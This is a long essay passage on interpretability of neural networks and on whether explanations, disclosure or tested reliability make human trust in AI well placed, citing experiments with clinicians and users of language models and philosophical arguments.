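| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation depends on the sample, the seed or uncorrected chance. | The salmon's brain |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the system badly. | A straight line drawn through one applicant's score, used far from that applicant |
| Several answers | Incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Direct debit and app |
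| Measuring the wrong thing | The evidence supports a different claim from the one made. | The probe on random BERT |

Collecting more data helps only with the first. The paper considers the third the most serious, because more of the same evidence will never reduce several answers to one. It calls an explanation identifiable if it answers a chosen set of questions about the system better than any other permitted explanation does. Adding a question, such as what happens when A is forced to 1 in the two-pathway network, can rule out some of the explanations that answered every earlier question correctly, but it can never add new ones.

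For claims like the probe's, the paper proposes comparing a trained network with random copies of it. The experimenter applies the same method to *B* random copies and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If that number is *m*, the probability of doing this well by random computation is at most about

*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 4 percent. If none match, 20 copies are enough to bring *p* below 5 percent. The trained network does not need retraining.

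The experimenters tested three claims this way, using 100 random copies for each. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random copies. When the probes had to name parts of speech, only those on the middle layers reliably beat probes on the random copies. The third claim was that a small language model represents where places are in the world. Its final layers passed the test, but the codes for the place names already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them.

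The comparison measures what training added, so a layer can fail it and still contain plenty of information about grammar. There may still be several explanations for a layer that passes, because an account that names only A and one that names only B could both do better on the two-pathway network than on a random one.

### Does retraining find the same features?

Researchers also find features in a model by training a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the model's activity. If these features are the real units of the model's computation, retraining the autoencoder from different random weights should produce the same ones.

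In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a researcher could not have identified them by checking whether their descriptions made sense.

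In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half reappeared almost every time, and one in ten almost never. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's but consistent with them, because Paulo and Belrose used much larger autoencoders for Llama and found that features reappear less often in larger ones.

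Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that kept reappearing made the autoencoder rebuild the activity much less accurately, while removing four times as many unstable features made little difference. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

The unstable features were not pure noise either, because one run's set covered nearly the same region of the network's activity as another's but divided it differently. Similarly, two people can describe every address in town with no direction in common if one uses north and east and the other uses two diagonal streets. In artificial data with known features, those that shared such a region reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others nearly always reappeared. This shows one way instability can arise, but it may not explain all of it.

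The share of features that recur across training runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders from three seeds on a very small model and varied how many features could be active at once. About 64 percent of features appeared in all three runs with a limit of 64, 56 percent with a limit of 128, and only 3 percent with a limit of 256. At the highest limit, most features were hardly ever active, but even among those in regular use, only about 16 percent were stable.

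Researchers may be able to tell which features to trust without retraining. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single run. Their method ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a method that used only how often a feature is active. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that, with suitable design choices, matched features from different runs can reach an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. They want researchers to measure this similarity routinely.

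Retraining an autoencoder can reveal that its features are spurious. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features reappeared across training runs, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Good performance is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has discovered something. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), versions with parts frozen at random values came within 3 to 8 percent of fully trained ones on one common test.

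### Can an explanation be useful without being unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Physicists use whichever is convenient. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of features, treating them as a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

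Several explanations can also be true at once. The rejected applicant would have reached 91 percent either by using less of his card limit or by both making no late payment and holding his accounts for longer. He can choose whichever change is easier. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that anyone can produce arbitrarily many explanations of this kind, and that methods make different assumptions about what an explanation is. Some methods, for instance, explain an input by comparing it with a reference case, so two analysts who choose different reference customers may disagree without either having made a mistake.

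The practical reply fails when someone uses an explanation for a purpose that nobody tested. "A produces the output" correctly predicts what the two-pathway network will do for every input. But if the output is harmful and an engineer removes A to stop it, B will still produce it. She needs a report that says either pathway is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of report, in which researchers publish every explanation that fits when the evidence cannot single one out. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm also needs the full set, because she cannot claim to have found that algorithm while another explanation fits equally well.

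### When agreement between methods is evidence

Another reply is to use several methods and trust what they agree on. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of the lender's 200 inputs. Each is right 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 199 at random. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 49 percent of cases and both will pick the same wrong input in about one case in 2,200, so when they agree, they are almost certainly right. But if a shared flaw means they always make the same mistakes, they will agree every time and still be right in only 70 percent of cases.

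*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets two requirements. Each method should be consistent with itself when someone varies how they apply it, and different methods should give consistent explanations in comparable situations. Agreement between methods matters only if the first requirement is met. The paper cites the biologist Richard Levins's saying that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", though independence is difficult to achieve.

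LIME and SHAP fail this condition in some cases. Slack and colleagues fooled both with the same trick, and both assign importance to suppressor variables. If a doctor wants to know which inputs are associated with a disease, agreement between LIME and SHAP on a suppressor variable will make her more confident in the wrong answer.

A method can also mislead when its explanations are consistent. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced much the same picture, because they depended more on the image than on the network. Besides being stable when nothing relevant has changed, a good method should give a different explanation when the model changes.

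Shared training conditions can also produce agreement. All the retraining experiments above with a reported data order used the same order for every seed, and Lim and colleagues accept that this probably made their features easier to match. Other researchers had used a published collection of autoencoders to match features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the matches.

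## Do disclosure and explanation make people trust AI for the right reasons?

When two explanation methods agree, a doctor will probably feel more confident in a model, whether or not the model is right. Explanations can therefore increase trust without making it more warranted. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, quote the goal of DARPA's explainable AI program, which was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Afroogh and colleagues describe making trust appropriate as calibrating it.

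People can trust an AI system too much or too little. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, distinguish misuse, where people follow an automated system's advice instead of checking it, from disuse, where they refuse to use the system. An explanation that only makes a system more convincing will reduce disuse but increase misuse.

### How experiments measure well-placed trust

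To show that trust in a system is well placed, researchers have to know which of its advice is right, then count how often people follow the right advice and how often they overrule the wrong advice. Asking people how much they trust the system, or observing whether they follow its advice, is not enough.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the network's recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows invented results for three versions of the system.

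| What she sees | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Recommendation and a persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 |
| Recommendation and an informative explanation | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation increases trust the most. It also improves her decisions, but only because the network is usually right. She catches two of its mistakes instead of ten. If the network were right only half the time and she followed its advice at the same rates, the persuasive explanation would reduce her correct decisions from about 62 in 100 to about 52. Experimenters who report only trust or overall accuracy can miss that she catches fewer mistakes.

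Some experiments also record a person's own answer before showing the AI's advice. The experimenters can then count how often people give up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used such measures with more than 220 dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more were better at accepting right advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice. The paper reports that trust explained 24 and 21 percent of the variation in these two measures, but its test statistics imply only about 6 and 4 percent.

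### The trial with 457 clinicians

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomized trial in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The clinicians were correct about 73 percent of the time on the two cases that came without AI input.

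In other cases they saw a prediction from an AI model, either a standard model that was reasonably accurate or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, in the form of a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The other 231 saw only the prediction.

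The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73 percent baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's own account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives three of these figures but omits the 9.1-point loss, which Physician's Weekly (2023) includes. Clinicians who saw the same biased predictions without explanations lost 11.3 points, so the 9.1-point loss does not show that explanations made clinicians worse. Before rounding, the difference is 2.3 points in favor of explanations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little, or not at all. They almost certainly did not undo the damage, because even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points below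 their baseline.

The result is striking because the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have made a clinician suspect that the model was estimating age instead of detecting pneumonia. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image the model used, and the clinician has to work out how it used them. Jabbour made a similar point about how much an explanation requires the clinician to understand. The trial tested only one kind of explanation, and it used written cases. A clearer explanation might work better, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients.

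Any explanation also has to overcome the influence of the advice itself, which can be strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Real products may make fewer mistakes than this, but the radiologists' skill did not protect them from wrong suggestions.

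### How much do explanations add on average?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who received AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked without AI, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the predictions alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The average person given both would outperform about 70 percent of the people working without AI, but only about 54 percent of those given just the predictions.

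Even the small benefit may be an overestimate. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the lowest, a gain Haag could not distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

Individual medical studies show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, a further increase small enough to be chance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. Seeing a model's prediction moved their estimates about two-thirds of the way toward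 it. Adding explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model, but it made them slightly more confident in their own estimates.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding explanations to an AI's suggestions did not increase how much doctors followed them. Several doctors commented that the variables listed as reasons seemed physiologically implausible. If a model has learned an association that makes no medical sense, an accurate explanation should put doctors off, so the lack of extra agreement is not necessarily a failure.

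Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak in their results, and it is weak by the scale they use. It doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more generously.

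The studies behind this average had widely different results, and about 78 percent of the variation is beyond what chance would explain. Given the paper's estimate of that variation, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

Some of the variation comes from differences between users. Cau and Spano (2025) measured people's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, explanations of individual predictions made people with a low need for cognition less likely to follow it and people with a high need more likely to. The amount of explanation may matter too. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, reports that several explanations at once can increase mental effort, and that some studies found no gain in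 trust.

### Empty explanations and readable models

Earlier work suggests why explanations can lead people to trust something without good reason. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. For a small request, 60 percent agreed when given no reason, 94 percent when told the person was in a rush, and 93 percent when told "because I have to make copies", which added no information. For a larger request, 24 percent agreed when given either no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent when given the real one. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

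In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in a prototype app that recommended food. Some users received real explanations, some received "placebic" ones that contained no information, and some received none. The placebic explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. The study had only 30 participants, and choosing a meal is a low-stakes decision, so it is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how often it does.

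Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to catch, even if the model is accurate and readable. In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see its workings were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants.

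Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues as saying that readable models may create distrust as well as trust, and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." A loan officer who can read a model has the information she needs to judge it, but she may be so busy reading its rules that she overlooks an odd entry in an applicant's file.

### What language models have changed

Developers used to add explanations to a system. Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, in fluent prose, and many people assume that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed this assumption in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea.

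In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
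|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is what well-placed trust requires. People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the experimenters had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.

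Whether sources should come with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If people agreed at the same rates as in the table, adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more correct answers when the AI was right more than about 57 percent of the time, and fewer when it was right less often than that. Many systems are far more accurate than that on ordinary factual questions, so adding explanations may improve people's average accuracy while making the AI's errors harder to catch. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

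People who already trust an AI may be less likely to check it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often and the underlying evidence less often. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small, and checking the evidence could also have reduced people's trust.

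#### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but probably could not check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

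| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgment, but their results are less clear. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They say in their introduction that written reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it, but in their data it was highest among people who saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge.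 People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, and were as accurate overall as the two-sided group, at 60.4 percent.

Only the two-sided explanation clearly moved both rates in the desired direction, but with fewer than 200 judgments in each group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The idea deserves a larger trial, particularly because a language model can produce the opposing argument as easily as the supporting one.

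#### Flaws that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether people notice that an explanation is bad. They showed 800 people a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. In some versions, they had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

| Version of the reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
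|---|---|---|
| No deliberate flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People caught contradictions and inventions fairly often, but most missed the missing steps, which were the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but had no measurable effect on how much they said they trusted the system. A company that relied on a trust questionnaire would therefore not notice that a change in tone had affected how often people reported errors.

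The paper says that people often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but flaws did reduce trust, by about a full point on the seven-point scale when the model had invented something. The experimenters asked everyone whether the reasoning contained an error before asking about trust, which probably made people more alert to errors than they would be in ordinary use.

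People's trust in an AI's answer also does not reliably depend on whether its explanation is faithful to the computation that produced it. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw each answer by itself rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. Users cannot see the computation, so they have little to judge by except how the explanation reads.

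*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people trusted an AI code reviewer significantly more when it linked its reasons to specific changes in the code. But the study measured trust with a questionnaire, which cannot show whether they also became better at spotting the reviewer's mistakes.

### Inconsistent answers and causal explanations

The few experiments on inconsistent explanations suggest that inconsistency can protect users from accepting wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3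 percent when the explanation was consistent. The experimenters didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may also have been easier.

Kim and colleagues mention earlier studies that found a similar effect when a model gave different answers to the same question. This conflicts with reproducibility, because a language model running on deterministic software repeats the same mistake, and users lose the warning they would get from seeing its answers vary.

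There is little evidence on causal explanations, and the closest studies concern counterfactual explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people compared counterfactual explanations with LIME and another method. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. Haag combined studies of performance and found that counterfactuals changed performance by −0.02 standard deviations compared with AI predictions alone (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.21).

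That interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Like the asthma entry, these explanations describe causes of a model's output, not causes in the world.

### Does admitting to AI use cost trust?

People can also disclose their own use of AI. In 2025 the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on people disclosing that they used AI in their work. In one case, a professor told students that AI had helped with grading. Across the experiments, participants had less trust in people who disclosed their use of AI than in people who did not.

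Schilke and Reimann attribute this loss of trust to legitimacy, because work done with AI seems to many people less proper, or less like what they expect from someone in that role. The loss appeared with different wordings of the disclosure, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and considered it accurate. People whose AI use was revealed by a third party were trusted even less than those who disclosed it themselves.

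This gives people a reason to keep quiet about using AI, at least if they expect not to be caught. Disclosure can therefore backfire for an individual, but the result doesn't show that it makes trust less well placed. Students who learn that a professor grades essays with AI should trust the grades less if the AI grades badly, but losing trust is a mistake if it grades well. An experimenter would have to vary the quality of the work and measure whether trust changed with it to tell which is happening.

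The experiments also measure trust in people who use AI, so they provide little evidence about trust in a company that publishes its model's test results. Attitudes may change once nearly everyone uses AI for a task, and admitting it may no longer seem improper.

### Acceptance without much trust

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without being willing to trust it. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. The share willing to trust it was 39 percent in advanced economies and 57 percent in emerging ones. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries the same year, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a median of 16 percent were more excited than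 concerned.

The questions in these surveys are about AI in general, which covers everything from a chatbot to a medical scanner. The surveys also do not vary how much people know about a system, so they cannot show whether disclosure or explanation would make anyone more willing to accept it. People may use a system they distrust because it is convenient and a mistake would do little harm.

People may also accept a system because of who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the calculations, but these made little difference to whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. That may be a sensible reason to trust the tool, but it would not help residents notice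 an error in the calculations.

*Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care* (Hassan, Kushniruk and Borycki, 2024) reviewed 50 articles and identified trust as a significant catalyst for adoption. The finding comes from themes in a mix of studies, reports and opinion pieces, so it shows more about what people in the field consider important than about how much a given increase in trust would increase use. The review also found that adoption still depends in many ways on legal and regulatory frameworks.

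At the 2024 Global Summit on Regulatory Science, about 200 participants discussed how food and drug regulators could use AI in their own work. Hartung, Whelan and colleagues (2025), in *Is regulatory science ready for artificial intelligence?*, report that participants agreed trust was the most important factor in getting AI accepted at these agencies. But they did not agree on what makes an AI system trustworthy, or on how to measure it.

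The discussion drew on a set of principles called TREAT (trustworthiness, reproducibility, explainability, applicability and transparency). Because trustworthiness is itself on the list, the list cannot settle whether trustworthiness consists of the other four. Participants also questioned most of those four. They pointed out that different models can make equally accurate predictions, so reproducibility would require consistent performance rather than an identical model. Some suggested that full disclosure may be impractical and could discourage innovation. Some also argued that explanations matter less if a model is consistently reliable, just as people may not ask a colleague with a good record to explain every decision.

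## Is understanding needed for justified trust, or is tested reliability enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record alone can justify trusting a large neural network. A colleague with a good record can usually explain her decisions when asked, but nobody can fully explain the network's.

Many philosophers use "trust" in a stronger sense than confidence. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that a person can betray our trust, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A driver may be annoyed when her car won't start, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed by it. We can call this stronger attitude moral trust.

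### The case for understanding

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trusting someone with a task requires good reason to believe that they are competent and would act on one's behalf. Suppose a client is committed to fighting climate change, and her broker knows this but earns her a good return by investing in coal power plants. She can reasonably feel betrayed even though she made money, and she could not have foreseen his choice from his record of good returns.

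Von Eschenbach sees the same problem in Deep Patient, a network that learned from the medical records of 700,000 people. It predicted diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia better than simpler methods did, but the researchers could not tell a patient which factors put him at risk. Von Eschenbach argues that people cannot judge whether a system works in their interests without some idea of how and why it reaches its results. They need to know the reasons for the particular decision but not everything about the system, just as a scan of the broker's brain would not help his client.

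The client could also have protected herself by reading the list of companies in her portfolio, without learning anything about how the broker thinks, so the example shows that returns were too narrow a test. A better argument for understanding is that people can only test for problems they have thought of. The lender's engineers had no reason to test whether their network depended on calls from the collections department until someone noticed that it did.

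*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from how scientists work together. A geneticist may depend on a statistical analysis that she lacks the training to check. According to what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view, the geneticist needs moral trust in the statistician, who could have been careless or dishonest, or could have made unacceptable choices about which errors to risk. Instruments fit this view easily. A biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who built it, because they understand how it works.

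Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a large neural network's processing, because even the developers do not understand it. She describes a printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers report a toaster almost regardless of what else was in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible, and could not ask anyone who knew how the classifier had reached its answer.

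### The case for a good record

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This view is called reliabilism. Most people can recognize a friend's face without being able to explain how, and a reliabilist holds that they are still justified in believing it is their friend.

Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it computational reliabilism. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, extend it to AI and describe three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

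- its technical performance, including tests of its accuracy and robustness
- the scientific knowledge and methods that went into building it
- the debate and further testing that its results go through among researchers

For example, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team advised caution with those patients. The researchers could debate this without examining how the system worked. But the example supports reliabilism about AI less than it seems to, because randomized trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients, and this justified prescribing it regardless of the system's own record.

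*Of Opaque Oracles*, forthcoming in *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that biologists widely rely on to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2020 the organizers of a contest compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so its developers could not have trained it on the answers. AlphaFold2 is a favorable case for reliabilism because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape whenever a prediction matters enough.

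Durán and Pozzi also argue that explanations cannot replace a good record. If engineers use a second, simpler model to explain a network, they need a reason to believe that the second model is accurate. They could explain the second model with a third, but then they would need a reason to believe the third. Eventually they must accept a model because it has done well in tests, and a reliabilist can ask why they did not accept the network for the same reason.

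Durán and Pozzi set a low standard of reliability, however. They define a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not", so a diagnostic system could qualify by being right 51 percent of the time. They also raise the problem of rare but serious failures. Suppose a system's diagnoses nearly always match those of cancer specialists, but it tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and they leave open whether doctors may go on relying on it.

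Rare mistakes are also hard to find by testing. If a system makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 test cases is

0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05

A perfect result on 3,000 cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such mistakes happen less than once in 1,000 cases. In general, *n* cases without a mistake support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the mistake rate. To show that a mistake happens less than once in a million cases, testers would need about three million cases without one.

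### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain from 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it works until 1971. Lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, and researchers are still unsure why. London concluded that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate at a particular task in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain how it works.

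Explanations that sound right have also led doctors to harm patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a randomized trial reported in 1989, 7.7 percent of patients taking one of two such drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 3.0 percent of those taking a placebo. Doctors understood how the drugs affected the heartbeat, but they wrongly inferred that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths.

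Even supporters of reliabilism do not want doctors to follow a reliable system automatically. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that an algorithm's output is rarely enough reason to make a diagnosis or prescribe a treatment. A doctor has to interpret it using her knowledge of the patient. She can reasonably believe the output and still be wrong to act on it, for instance if the patient has an allergy that was never entered into the system.

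### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen's argument depends on what taking responsibility for a system requires. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, distinguishes two possible requirements: fully understanding how the system works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers of opaque systems can meet only the weaker requirement, and Peters argues that it is enough.

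Peters compares a developer to the parent of a three-year-old. The parent does not fully understand why the child acts as he does, and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system, but the parent is still responsible for the damage the child causes. Peters also worries that the stronger requirement would let companies avoid responsibility by saying that nobody can understand their products.

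The comparison shows that someone can be liable for a system without understanding it, but not that they can vouch for its outputs. If the child says he saw a burglar, his parents' liability for broken windows gives the police no reason to believe him. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a 2024 rejoinder, quoted in *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024). She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their tools, but denies that they can take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. That would require someone who could explain on request why the system classified a case as it did.

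Peters replies that developers know a good deal about their systems and can influence what the systems learn. They choose the training data, and they can look for inputs that have little or no effect on the results, remove or change them, and retrain. He also denies holding that reliability is enough. He thinks scientists can trust the developers of an opaque system if the system is accurate, AI experts have validated it, scientists helped design it, the developers monitor and control it, and its post-hoc explanations are plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful.

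That last condition brings Peters close to Koskinen's position, and they differ mainly over how faithful an explanation has to be. Peters wants developers to test explanations in several ways, such as comparing LIME with SHAP and changing the inputs that the explanations highlight. Changing the inputs is the better test because LIME and SHAP can share the same flaw. Peters also suggests that trust can come in degrees, so scientists could trust research that uses opaque AI somewhat less than other research without rejecting it.

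### Is there a double standard?

Human experts cannot fully explain their decisions either. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers could never meet. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of someone who says she chose a seat because it was comfortable, when she actually chose it because of her handedness. Peters argues that if Koskinen's requirement ruled out everyone whose thinking is partly hidden, no scientist could trust another.

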